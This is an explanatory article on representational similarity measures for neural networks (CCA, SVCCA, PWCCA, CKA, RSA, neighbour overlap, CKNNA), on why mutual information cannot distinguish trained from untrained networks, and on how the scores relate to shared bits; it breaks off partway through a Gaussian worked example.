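# Representational similarity measures as evidence that neural networks share information

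## Why researchers measure similarity when the claim is about shared information

Representational similarity measures quantify how alike the internal activity of two systems is when both receive the same inputs. The systems may be two artificial neural networks, or a network and a brain area. Machine learning researchers and neuroscientists use these measures to judge whether systems that learned separately represent the world in the same way. The most common measures are centered kernel alignment (CKA), canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and nearest-neighbour overlap.

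Much of the current interest goes back to Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), who argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They reasoned that a model that has to handle more data and more tasks needs a representation that captures more information about the world behind the data, but their own measurements are similarity scores. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, says in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that half the community finds the hypothesis obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong.

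Some of that dispute is about which inputs to test and which layers to look at. A more basic problem is that none of the usual similarity scores computes information, which has an exact definition and is measured in bits.

### Representations as tables

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, one for each artificial neuron. If a researcher feeds in n inputs and records a layer of d neurons, the result is a table with n rows and d columns. Each row is the layer's response to one input, and each column is one neuron's response to all of them. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines a representation as this table. The rows are often easier to picture as n points in a space of d dimensions.

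Two such tables do not line up cell by cell. The layers may have different numbers of neurons, and even when they have the same number, the order of the columns is arbitrary, so neuron 12 in one network has no special connection with neuron 12 in another.

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) was an early study of whether separately trained networks learn the same thing. The researchers trained four copies of one image classifier on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random starting weights. All four reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. That left open whether they had learned the same features or four different sets that worked equally well.

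Two networks trained on the same photographs might have similar representations because both learned the quirks of that collection. It would be harder for such quirks to explain similarity between a network trained only on images and one trained only on text.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measured in bits. If X has N equally likely values, its entropy is log₂ N.

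Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) writes this as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

Suppose someone draws one of four cards at random: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle or a blue square. System A records only the colour, system B records both colour and shape, and system C records only the shape. A's record has an entropy of 1 bit. B's record includes the colour, which leaves no uncertainty about A's record, so A and B share 1 bit. C's record leaves the colour as uncertain as before, so A and C share no information.

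The way the systems write down their records doesn't affect how much information they share. B could store the four cards as 1, 2, 3 and 4, or as four arbitrary strings of digits, and it would still share 1 bit with A. In general, mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of either variable, meaning any change that someone could undo exactly. This looks ideal for comparing networks, because the order of the neurons, the scale of their activity and the width of the layer don't affect it.

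Theories of abstraction also state their claims in terms of information. A shared abstraction is a summary of the world, far smaller than the raw data, that different learners each come to encode. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* predicts that a wide variety of minds will settle on approximately the same abstractions. These theories use information because, as Wentworth and Lorell (2025) explain in *Natural Latents*, two models can make identical predictions with quite different internal variables. The test is therefore whether one model's variable determines the other's, with any shortfall counted as leftover entropy.

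### Ten bits for any pair of networks

Mutual information would seem to be the obvious measure, then. It fails for a simple reason.

If one image is chosen from 1,024 distinct, equally likely images, the entropy of the choice is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Networks A and B are deterministic, so the same image always produces the same vector of activations in each. If each network also gives every image a different vector, A's vector has an entropy of 10 bits. B's vector identifies the image, and the image determines A's vector, so B's vector leaves no uncertainty about A's. The two networks therefore share 10 − 0 = 10 bits.

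That calculation doesn't depend on training. The result is 10 bits for two excellent classifiers, for an excellent classifier and a network with random weights, and for a network and a list of the images' file numbers. It is also 10 bits if B is a language model that reads 1,024 distinct captions. Shuffling the captions so that each image has the wrong one doesn't change the result, because any fixed pairing of distinct items lets a reader look up one from the other.

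All of this assumes that networks keep their inputs distinct. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in transformers, the standard design for language models, two different prompts lead to different internal states at the last word with probability one. The distance between the two states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, a kind of smooth function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The researchers gave an example of weights for which the states differ, so the distance cannot be zero everywhere. Randomly drawn starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same state, and the researchers showed that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot move the weights into the set where the states match. They also ran billions of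 comparisons on six language models and found no matching states. The proof does not cover rounded (quantized) numbers or activation functions with sharp corners.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) reached a similar conclusion for other kinds of network, about the information that a layer shares with the input. If each neuron's response function is strictly increasing, almost every choice of weights keeps a finite set of inputs distinct, so the shared information equals the entropy of the input throughout training, which is 12 bits for the paper's 4,096 inputs. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) notes a partial exception for the common ReLU function, which turns every negative number into zero and so can merge inputs, lowering the shared information. A network that merged the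 1,024 images into 512 pairs could share at most 9 bits with anything. But the amount would depend only on which images had merged, not on how the remaining 512 points were arranged.

Narrowing the question to something the network is meant to classify, such as whether a picture shows a dog, does not help either. A vector that identifies the image also determines its label, so an untrained network that keeps its inputs distinct contains all the information about dogs that the images contain.

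Continuous inputs make the problem worse because the mutual information between input and layer can be infinite. Outside such clear-cut cases, researchers have to estimate it from samples. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) explains why this goes wrong. If each variable's range is ten times the size of the finest detail in the data, ten dimensions in total require far more than ten billion samples. Traditional methods often fail at about ten dimensions, whereas a layer may have thousands of neurons. Estimators that are themselves neural networks can handle more dimensions, but they also have limits. One popular method, InfoNCE, cannot report more than the logarithm of its batch size, which is 7 bits for batches of 128, so at that batch size it would underestimate even the 10 bits above. The paper does report reliable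 estimates in 500 dimensions from as few as 256 samples, on artificial data in which the dependence ran through a small number of hidden variables. Better estimation does not remove the main problem, because even a perfect estimate of the 10 bits would not distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

When Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every neuron, inputs whose vectors lay close together became hard to tell apart. Mutual information then fell during training as images of the same class drew together, and it was roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remained distinguishable. This quantity is meaningful because the noise makes it depend on distances between points. It also depends on the amount of noise, which the researcher has to choose for an ordinary artificial network, since unlike a brain it has no noise of its own.

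### The case for setting mutual information aside

Researchers had used mutual information to compare networks before, on a smaller scale. Li and colleagues matched each neuron in one of their classifiers with the most correlated neuron in another. They then repeated the matching with mutual information, in case correlation had missed a more complicated dependence. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same, and they concluded that correlation was adequate.

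The measure could work there because it compared two single neurons at a time. The formula treats a neuron's activation as a discrete value, and one neuron with a limited set of values cannot identify the image, so some pairs of neurons can share more information than others. Pairs of whole layers cannot differ in this way, because a whole layer can identify the image.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that mutual information is "not useful" for comparing whole layers. Mutual information does not change under any invertible transformation, however complicated. Two representations computed from the same input also cannot share more information with each other than either shares with the input, though this is only an upper limit, and a useful measure might still vary beneath it. The paper's example of fully invertible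 networks is a stronger objection. Every layer of such a network allows exact recovery of the input, so any two layers share the input's entire entropy, and the first and last layers count as the same. This example concerned a special design, but the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues extends much the same argument to ordinary language models.

Layers differ in how easily a simple classifier can use their information. Kornblith and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer of several image networks, and in the shallower networks its accuracy rose steadily with depth. No layer can hold more information about the class of an image than the image itself does. The later layers improved the form of that information by arranging the images so that a flat boundary could better separate one class from another.

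In the neuroscience paper *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) write that the geometry of a representation, meaning the arrangement of its points, captures the information available to linear decoders. Sets of neurons that respond to different things can produce the same geometry.

Similarity scores measure how similarly two systems arrange their representations of the tested inputs. Several of them compare the distances between inputs in one system with the distances between the same inputs in the other, which the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky, speaking to Quanta Magazine, called "measuring the similarity of similarities". For many purposes, this may be more useful to know than how many bits the systems share, but neither can automatically be inferred from the other.

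### Invariance

To say that two arrangements are alike, a researcher has to decide which differences to ignore. An invariance of a score is a change to a representation that leaves the score unaltered. In the notation of Klabunde and colleagues, a score m is invariant to a family of transformations if m(R, R′) = m(φ(R), φ′(R′)) for all tables R and R′ and all φ and φ′ in the family. They list six families that matter in practice:

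- reordering the neurons;
- rotating or reflecting the whole set of points, which keeps all distances and angles and includes reordering as a special case;
- multiplying every number by the same positive factor, which keeps angles and changes all distances in proportion;
- shifting every point by the same amount, which keeps distances;
- applying any invertible linear map, which may stretch some directions and squeeze others;
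- combining an invertible linear map with a shift.

Mutual information goes beyond the list because it is also unaffected by invertible changes that bend and fold the space. A small example shows how an invertible change can alter which inputs are neighbours. Suppose three inputs are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the second is nearest to the first. Multiplying the first coordinate by ten moves the second input to (10, 0), which leaves the third nearest to the first. Dividing by ten undoes the change, so no information is lost, but a score based on neighbours would change.

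Researchers disagree about whether a similarity score should change when a representation is transformed by an invertible linear map. One argument for ignoring all such maps is that the next layer of the network could reverse them without affecting the output. Kornblith and colleagues replied that training is sensitive to scale, because gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the data vary most. They also found that networks with different starting weights tend to share those directions, so a score that ignores scale misses this similarity.

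Kornblith and colleagues also proved that if a score is unchanged by all invertible linear maps, it is the same for every layer with at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, apart from degenerate cases. With 1,024 images and layers of 1,024 neurons or more, such a score would be as uninformative as the 10 bits. They therefore preferred a score that is unchanged by rotation and uniform scaling but changes with uneven stretching. CKA has that property, unlike CCA, so the two can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of tables.

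## How the similarity scores are computed

Suppose two models each have a single neuron and receive the same four inputs, a, b, c and d. Model 1 places the inputs at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line, and model 2 places them at 0, 1, 8 and 10. Both models keep the inputs in the same order and place a close to b. They differ in where they place c, which is closer to b in model 1 and closer to d in model 2. The standard similarity scores for this pair range from 0.67 to 0.92, depending on the method.

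Every score starts from two tables of activations, X and Y. Matching rows must belong to the same input, or to the two halves of a pair such as an image and its caption. Most methods also centre the columns by subtracting each neuron's average, so that shifting the whole set of points doesn't change the score. The averages here are 2.75 and 4.75, so centring turns model 1's positions into −2.75, −1.75, 0.25 and 4.25, and model 2's into −4.75, −3.75, 3.25 and 5.25.

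### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in X and a weighted sum of the neurons in Y whose values rise and fall together as closely as possible across the inputs. With w and v as the two lists of weights, the first canonical correlation is

ρ₁ = max over w and v of corr(Xw, Yv).

The method then finds a second pair of weighted sums with the highest possible correlation, requiring each to be uncorrelated with any earlier sum from its own table. It repeats this step until it has p pairs, where p is the number of columns in the narrower table. This gives p correlations between 0 and 1.

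In practice, a computer finds all the canonical correlations at once. The calculation in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) first "whitens" each table, rotating and stretching it until every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. The canonical correlations are then the singular values of the covariance matrix between the two whitened tables.

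Researchers reduce the list of correlations to one number by taking either the mean, (1/p) Σ ρᵢ, or the mean square, (1/p) Σ ρᵢ². The mean square equals the share of variance in the whitened X that a linear regression on Y can explain. The two summaries can rank pairs of models differently. If one pair has correlations of 1 and 0 and another has 0.5 and 0.5, both means are 0.5, but the mean squares are 0.5 and 0.25 respectively.

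In the four-point example, each table has one column, so there are no weights to choose and CCA reduces to an ordinary correlation. The products of the two models' centred positions sum to 42.75, and the squared centred positions sum to 28.75 for model 1 and 74.75 for model 2. The canonical correlation is 42.75 / √(28.75 × 74.75) = 0.92, and its square is 0.85.

CCA searches through every weighted sum of the neurons, so the correlations stay the same if the columns of either table are first mixed or stretched by an invertible linear map. Adding a constant to each column doesn't change them either.

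### Why CCA fails for wide layers

That freedom becomes a problem when a layer has many neurons. Suppose model 1 gains two neurons, so that an input at position x now produces the three values x, x² and x³. A cubic curve can pass through any four heights at four different positions, so some weighted sum of the three neurons, plus a constant, reproduces model 2's positions of 0, 1, 8 and 10 exactly. The canonical correlation rises from 0.92 to 1. It would also be 1 for any other positions in model 2, such as 10, 0, 1 and 8, unless all four were the same.

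Kornblith and colleagues proved a theorem about similarity scores that are unchanged by invertible linear maps. Let X and Y be tables with n rows and p columns, and let the n rows of each be linearly independent, which requires p to be at least n. Adding p − n suitable rows to X gives a square, invertible table X′, and doing the same to Y gives Y′. Then A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible, and XA = Y. If a score s is unchanged by such maps, then s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z) for any third representation Z, so X and Y have the same similarity to Z whatever the two networks have learned.

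The theorem depends on the number of independent dimensions, which may be smaller than the number of neurons. It doesn't apply, for example, to a layer with 5,000 neurons whose activity varies in only 50 directions when the layer is tested on 1,024 inputs. Centring lowers the threshold by one, which is why three neurons were enough for four inputs.

CCA also gets worse well before the threshold. After centring, the columns of a table with 1,024 rows lie in a space of 1,023 dimensions. Two layers that each fill 768 of those dimensions must share at least 768 + 768 − 1,023 = 513 dimensions, so at least 513 of the 768 canonical correlations are exactly 1. The mean correlation is therefore at least 513/768, or about 0.67, even if the layers are unrelated.

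These are realistic sizes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) used 1,024 image–caption pairs to repeat Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models, and representation widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. Plain CCA would be useless for the wider models.

### SVCCA and PWCCA

Two variants of CCA try to limit the influence of unimportant directions. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) argued in *SVCCA* that the directions in which a layer varies least are mostly noise. Their method applies a singular value decomposition to each table and keeps just enough of the highest-variance directions to explain 99% of the total variance. It then runs CCA on those directions and reports the mean correlation. They also had evidence that a layer needs few of its directions. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small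 photographs in ten classes, they reduced a layer of 512 neurons to the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest, and the network's accuracy hardly changed.

Dropping directions can bring a wide layer below the theorem's threshold, but the remaining directions all count equally, whether they carry half of the variance or a thousandth of it. As Kornblith and colleagues point out, SVCCA is unaffected by an invertible linear map only if the retained directions stay the same. Raghu and colleagues describe it as unaffected by any such map, but a map that stretches a weak direction may cause that direction to be kept under the 99% rule, which changes the set of directions used in the second step. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) keeps the top ten components of each table instead of using the 99% rule.

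Morcos and colleagues kept all the directions and instead changed how the correlations are averaged. They had compared a layer at different moments in training with its final state, and found that many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled first stayed stable for the rest of training, while the 100 that settled least soon lost their correlation with their earlier state. They concluded that the less settled directions were probably noise, and that a plain mean would make two networks look less similar than they are.

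Their projection-weighted version, PWCCA, gives each correlation a weight. If hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of X's neurons and xⱼ is the j-th neuron, both written as lists of n values, then

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩| and PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ.

PWCCA gives a large weight to a direction that accounts for much of the neurons' activity. In a test on artificial data with some shared and some unrelated dimensions, the unweighted mean of the correlations fell steeply as the share of unrelated dimensions grew. PWCCA barely changed, and SVCCA fell by an intermediate amount.

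The weights come from X alone, so comparing X with Y can give a different result from comparing Y with X. Rotating X also changes the score, because the formula adds up absolute values neuron by neuron and a rotation mixes the neurons. By the formula above, reordering the neurons only rearranges the terms of a sum, although Klabunde and colleagues list PWCCA as sensitive to neuron order. Gröger and colleagues use a different formula, which they say follows the original code. They add up the absolute values of hᵢ itself over the inputs, so two papers that report PWCCA may not have calculated the same thing.

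### Centered kernel alignment

CKA first measures how similar each pair of inputs is within one model, which for n inputs gives a table K with n rows and n columns. It does the same in the other model to get a table L, then compares K with L without matching neurons or directions between the models. A function that measures the similarity of two inputs is called a kernel. The simplest kernel is the dot product, which multiplies the two inputs' activation vectors neuron by neuron and adds up the results.

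With one neuron, the dot product is the product of two centred positions. For a and b, this is (−2.75) × (−1.75) = 4.8 in model 1, and 17.8 in model 2. For a and d, it is −11.7 in model 1 and −24.9 in model 2, so these two inputs lie on opposite sides of the mean in both models. The models differ on c and d, for which the product is 1.1 in model 1 and 17.1 in model 2.

The next step combines the two tables into one number, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

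HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)², where H = I − 11ᵀ/n.

Multiplying by H on both sides centres a table, so that each row and column has an average of zero. The trace, tr, then multiplies every entry of one table by the matching entry of the other and adds up the products. Statisticians developed HSIC as a test of whether two variables are independent, and how it relates to mutual information is a separate matter. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so CKA divides by the value that each table gives when compared with itself:

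CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)).

In the example, the 16 products add up to 42.75² = 1,827.6, and the denominator is 28.75 × 74.75 = 2,149.1, since the factor (n − 1)² cancels. Linear CKA is therefore 0.85, the same as the mean squared canonical correlation. These two measures are always equal when each model has one neuron, but they generally differ when there are more.

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, treating each as one long list of numbers. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) shows why this cosine, unlike cosines in general, is never negative. Each centred table can be written as a smaller table times its own transpose, UUᵀ for one and VVᵀ for the other. The cosine's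 numerator, the sum of the products of the tables' matching entries, then equals the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV, which cannot be below zero.

The same paper shows that centring is essential. In its example, a fraction α of the points lies at (−1, 0) with the label −1, and the rest lie at (1, 0) with the label +1. The positions match the labels perfectly, and centred alignment is 1 for every α. An earlier version without centring gives √(α² + (1 − α)²), which falls to 0.71 when the two groups are equally large. On splice, a real classification problem, the correlation between a kernel's alignment and its accuracy was 0.95 with centring and −0.45 without.

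For dot products there is also a shortcut. Comparing the two tables of inputs gives the same number as adding up the squared covariances between every neuron in X and every neuron in Y, so

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Rotating either table leaves all three of these quantities unchanged, and a uniform scaling cancels out, which gives CKA the invariances that Kornblith and colleagues wanted.

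### Why high-variance directions dominate CKA

Kornblith and colleagues rewrote both scores in terms of each table's principal directions, the ones that SVCCA also uses. Let uᵢ be the pattern of values that the i-th principal direction of X takes across the inputs, scaled to length one, and let λᵢ be the variance along that direction. (Using the sum of squares instead makes no difference here.) Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same things for Y. Then, with p again the number of columns in the narrower table,

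mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p,

linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² × √Σμⱼ²).

CCA and CKA both add up the overlaps between the patterns, but CCA counts every overlap equally, while CKA multiplies each one by the variances of the two patterns. Since whitening makes all the variances equal, the mean squared correlation from CCA equals the linear CKA of the whitened tables, apart from a factor that depends on the tables' widths.

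Suppose each of two models has two principal directions, with variances of 9 and 1. If the models agree completely on the first direction and their second directions are unrelated, linear CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99. If they agree only on the second, it is 1/82, or about 0.01. CCA gives 0.5 in both cases.

CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance, which is appropriate if those directions carry most of what a network uses. But an important distinction that two networks share will barely affect the score if it accounts for only 1% of the variance. A high score may also mean only that the networks agree on one or two dominant directions.

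### Two adjustments to CKA

Other kernels can replace the dot product, most often the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²). It is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. With a small σ, only close neighbours have a similarity much above zero, so the score mostly reflects the fine structure of the representation. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fixed fraction of the median distance between inputs, which keeps the score unchanged when all distances grow by the same factor. They tried fractions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and found that RBF and linear kernels usually gave similar results. With a fraction of 0.4, the four-point example has a score of 0.81.

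The other adjustment deals with small samples. Every input is perfectly similar to itself in both models, and these diagonal entries push CKA upward when there are few inputs and many neurons. Unbiased (or "debiased") CKA replaces HSIC, in both the numerator and the denominator, with an estimate that sets the diagonals to zero. Writing K° and L° for the tables without their diagonals, the estimate is

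[tr(K°L°) + (1ᵀK°1)(1ᵀL°1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK°L°1) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

The extra terms do the centring. Unlike the ordinary version, unbiased CKA can be slightly negative. Klabunde and colleagues note that the bias correction matters most when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs.

### Representational similarity analysis

RSA comes from neuroscience, where researchers can rarely match a recorded brain cell or a point in a scan with a particular artificial neuron, so it uses the distances between inputs within each representation instead. According to *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), the table of these distances shows which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasizes and which it plays down.

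RSA requires choosing how to measure the distance between two inputs within a model and how to compare the two models' distance tables. In the original form, the distance is one minus the correlation between the two inputs' activity patterns. Each table is symmetric, so for n inputs only the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal are used. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two lists of entries, which depends only on the ranks of the distances. Other researchers use Pearson correlation at this stage, as *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) does.

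A correlation between activity patterns needs more than one neuron, so the four-point example has to use plain distances:

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a–b | 1 | 1 |
| b–c | 2 | 7 |
| a–c | 3 | 8 |
| c–d | 4 | 2 |
| b–d | 6 | 9 |
| a–d | 7 | 10 |

The order of the distances is largely the same in both models, except that c–d is the fourth-smallest in model 1 and the second-smallest in model 2. The Spearman correlation is 0.83. The Pearson correlation is only 0.67, because it also depends on the sizes of the distances, and model 2 has a wide gap between its two pairs of points. If a paper reports "RSA" without naming both choices, readers cannot tell which of these numbers it is reporting.

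These choices also affect which transformations leave the score unchanged. Rotating a representation doesn't change Euclidean distances, but it can change the correlation between two activity patterns, because that correlation depends on each pattern's average over the neurons. RSA with Euclidean distances is close to CKA. The squared distance between two points is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their dot product, and centring the table of squared distances removes the lengths and leaves only the dot products. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* therefore treats RSA with an extra centring step as equivalent to CKA.

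### Neighbour overlap and CKNNA

Neighbour overlap drops most of the information about distances. For each input i, it finds the set N(i) of the k inputs closest to it in the first model and the set M(i) of the k closest in the second. The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k.

With k = 1 in the example, the nearest neighbour of a is b in both models, that of b is a, and that of d is c. The nearest neighbour of c is b in model 1 but d in model 2. Three of the four inputs match, so the score is 0.75. Each input has three possible neighbours, so random choices would match a third of the time. In general, the chance level is k/(n − 1) for every pair of layers, whereas CKA's chance level varies with the layers' effective dimension, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) calculates.

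Neighbour overlap doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are, their order within a set, or what happens to distant points. If model 2 had placed c and d at 1,000 and 1,002 instead of 8 and 10, the overlap would still be 0.75, while linear CKA would fall from 0.85 to 0.71. Huh and colleagues preferred this kind of score because, they argued, it may not be important for two models to agree on exactly how dissimilar an orange is from Bill Gates.

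Rotating or uniformly scaling all the points does not change the neighbour overlap. Shifting them also leaves it unchanged when researchers choose neighbours by ordinary distance. But many use cosine similarity instead, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors at the origin. A shift changes those angles, so it can change the overlap.

Papers use the names of these scores inconsistently. A related score, the Jaccard version, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of inputs that appear in either set. If two sets of ten share five members, neighbour overlap is 5/10 and the Jaccard score is 5/15. Huh and colleagues describe their score as the Jaccard version in a summary table, but their formula computes neighbour overlap. "Mutual nearest neighbours" also has an older meaning, which Lu and colleagues define. In that sense, a point from one set and a point from another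 are mutual neighbours if each is among the other's closest points, which requires both sets to lie in the same space. mKNN never measures distances between vectors from different models, so it can compare models of different widths.

CKNNA, which Huh and colleagues introduced, is a compromise between CKA and neighbour overlap. It multiplies matching entries of the two centred similarity tables, as CKA does, but only for pairs in which input j is among the k nearest neighbours of input i in both models. It then divides by the corresponding totals for each model compared with itself:

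CKNNA(K, L) = S(K, L) / √(S(K, K) × S(L, L)),

where S is the restricted sum of products. If k covers the whole evaluation set, the result is essentially ordinary CKA, except that the formula leaves out each input's similarity to itself. If all the similarities that remain count as 1, the sum turns into neighbour overlap. So k works as a dial between a score for the whole arrangement and one for its local detail. In the four-point example, with k = 1 and centred positions, CKNNA is 0.79. Gröger and colleagues write the formula slightly differently, centring the tables after removing the non-neighbours, and their version gives 0.77.

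### From a network to a single score

A transformer divides a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer produces a vector for each token. An image transformer does the same for patches of the picture, and often adds a "class token" whose vector stands for the whole image. Researchers calculate similarity scores from a table with one row per input, so they first have to turn each input's vectors into one row.

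Huh and colleagues represented each image by the vector for its class token and each caption by the average of its token vectors. When they used only the caption's last token, they found no strong sign of similarity between the language and vision models. They also tried placing the caption in a prompt that ended just before the model would name what the image shows, and using the prompt's last token. This gave trends similar to those from averaging, with slightly lower scores. A low score can therefore reflect a poor choice of vector rather than a real difference between the models.

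Convolutional networks, an older design for images, raise a similar question about what counts as a neuron, because they apply the same set of filters at every position in an image. A layer with 64 filters on a grid of 32 by 32 positions produces 65,536 numbers per image. Raghu and colleagues treated each number as a neuron when they compared different layers. When they compared two versions of the same layer, they treated each position as a separate input, which gives 64 neurons and 1,024 rows per image. Morcos and colleagues averaged each filter over all positions. The choice can be critical for CCA, because treating each number as a neuron easily takes a layer past the width threshold, while treating each position as a separate input keeps it well below.

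Transformers tend to have a few activations that are far larger than the rest. Because CKA gives so much weight to high-variance directions, one such neuron could determine most of the score, so Huh and colleagues clipped values above the 95th percentile. Clipping acts on individual neurons, so rotating the activations beforehand can change the final result even if the score itself ignores rotation. Huh and colleagues also scaled every input's vector to length one, which makes the dot product of two vectors equal to their cosine similarity and removes any information in the vectors' lengths.

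The last decision is which layers to compare, since there is no reason to expect layer 10 of a vision model to correspond to layer 10 of a language model. Huh and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of layers and reported the highest, a practice they took from Brain-Score, a project that compares networks with brain recordings. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that means choosing the highest of 768 scores. This maximum is evidence only that some layer of one model resembles some layer of the other, and it tends to rise with the number of layer pairs even when the models are unrelated. For the main results, they used ten neighbours and 1,024 image–caption pairs from Wikipedia.

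The table covers the usual form of each score, before any clipping or scaling. It lists what the score ignores, what it detects, and its value for the four-point example. Each model in that example has only one neuron, so SVCCA has nothing to discard, PWCCA has nothing to reweight, and both give the same result as CCA.

| Score | What it ignores | What it detects | Four-point example |
|---|---|---|---|
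| CCA | Shifts and all invertible linear maps | Directions in the two models that correlate, whatever their variance | 0.92 (mean), 0.85 (mean squared) |
| SVCCA | Shifts, rotation, uniform scaling, and low-variance directions | Correlated directions among those that explain most of the variance | 0.92 |
| PWCCA | Shifts and uniform scaling; also any invertible linear map of the second model | Correlated directions, weighted by their share of the first model's activity | 0.92 |
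| Linear CKA | Shifts, rotation and uniform scaling | Agreement on the similarity of all pairs of inputs, mainly along high-variance directions | 0.85 |
| RBF CKA | Shifts and rotation; also uniform scaling if the bandwidth follows the median distance | Agreement on which inputs are close, more local as the bandwidth shrinks | 0.81 (bandwidth 0.4 of the median) |
| RSA (ordinary distances) | Shifts, rotation and uniform scaling; with Spearman, any change that keeps the order of the distances | Agreement on which pairs of inputs are far apart and which are close | 0.83 (Spearman), 0.67 (Pearson) |
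| Neighbour overlap | Any change that keeps each input's set of k nearest neighbours | Agreement on which inputs are nearest to each other | 0.75 (k = 1) |
| CKNNA | Rotation, uniform scaling, and the similarity of inputs that are not neighbours | Agreement on neighbours and on how similar they are | 0.79 (k = 1) |

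## Mathematical results on what a score implies about mutual information

Most similarity scores run from 0 to 1, while mutual information is measured in bits and has no fixed upper limit. Only CCA has an exact conversion into bits. The conversion assumes that the two representations are jointly Gaussian, meaning that any weighted sum of their neurons' activations follows a bell curve across the inputs.

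### The formula for Gaussian representations

If X and Y are jointly Gaussian and have canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, their mutual information in bits is

I(X;Y) = −½ Σ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²).

*Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) calls the formula well known, citing a 1998 work by Borga. The derivation appears in *On the Distribution of the Information Density of Gaussian Random Vectors* (2021). CCA rewrites each representation as a list of weighted sums, an invertible linear change that preserves the mutual information. Each weighted sum correlates only with its partner in the other list, and Gaussian variables that don't correlate are independent. The mutual information is therefore a sum over the pairs of partners, in which a pair with correlation ρ adds −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

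A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 0.2 bits of mutual information, 0.9 to 1.2 bits, 0.99 to 2.8 bits and 0.999 to 4.5 bits. At exactly 1 the mutual information is infinite, as *A New Approach to Lossy Network Compression* (2019) notes, because one real number then determines another to unlimited precision.

The usual CCA scores average the correlations instead of adding up logarithms, so they can reverse a ranking by mutual information even when everything is Gaussian. Suppose one pair of networks has canonical correlations of 0.999 and 0, and another has 0.75 and 0.75. The second pair has the higher mean (0.75 against 0.50) and the higher mean square, but it shares only 1.2 bits, while the first pair shares 4.5. The averages also fall when the networks have more unrelated directions. Adding 98 of them to each network would divide the mean by 50 and leave the number of shared bits unchanged.

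For Gaussian data, a CCA score sets a minimum on mutual information. According to *Database Alignment with Gaussian Features* (2019), the mutual information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) is at least half the sum of the squared canonical correlations. If 100 canonical correlations have a mean square of 0.25, the representations must share at least 12.5 nats, or about 18 bits. The score sets no maximum, because a single correlation close enough to 1 can add any number of bits while hardly changing the mean.

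### How CKA can reverse the order

CKA weights directions by their variance, which doesn't appear in the Gaussian formula. Take two pairs of Gaussian representations with 100 directions each and enough inputs to make sampling error negligible.

- In pair A, the two networks share one direction, which has a variance of 100 in both and a correlation of 0.99. The other 99 directions in each network have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to anything in the other network.
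- In pair B, all 100 directions have a variance of 1, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with a partner in the other network.

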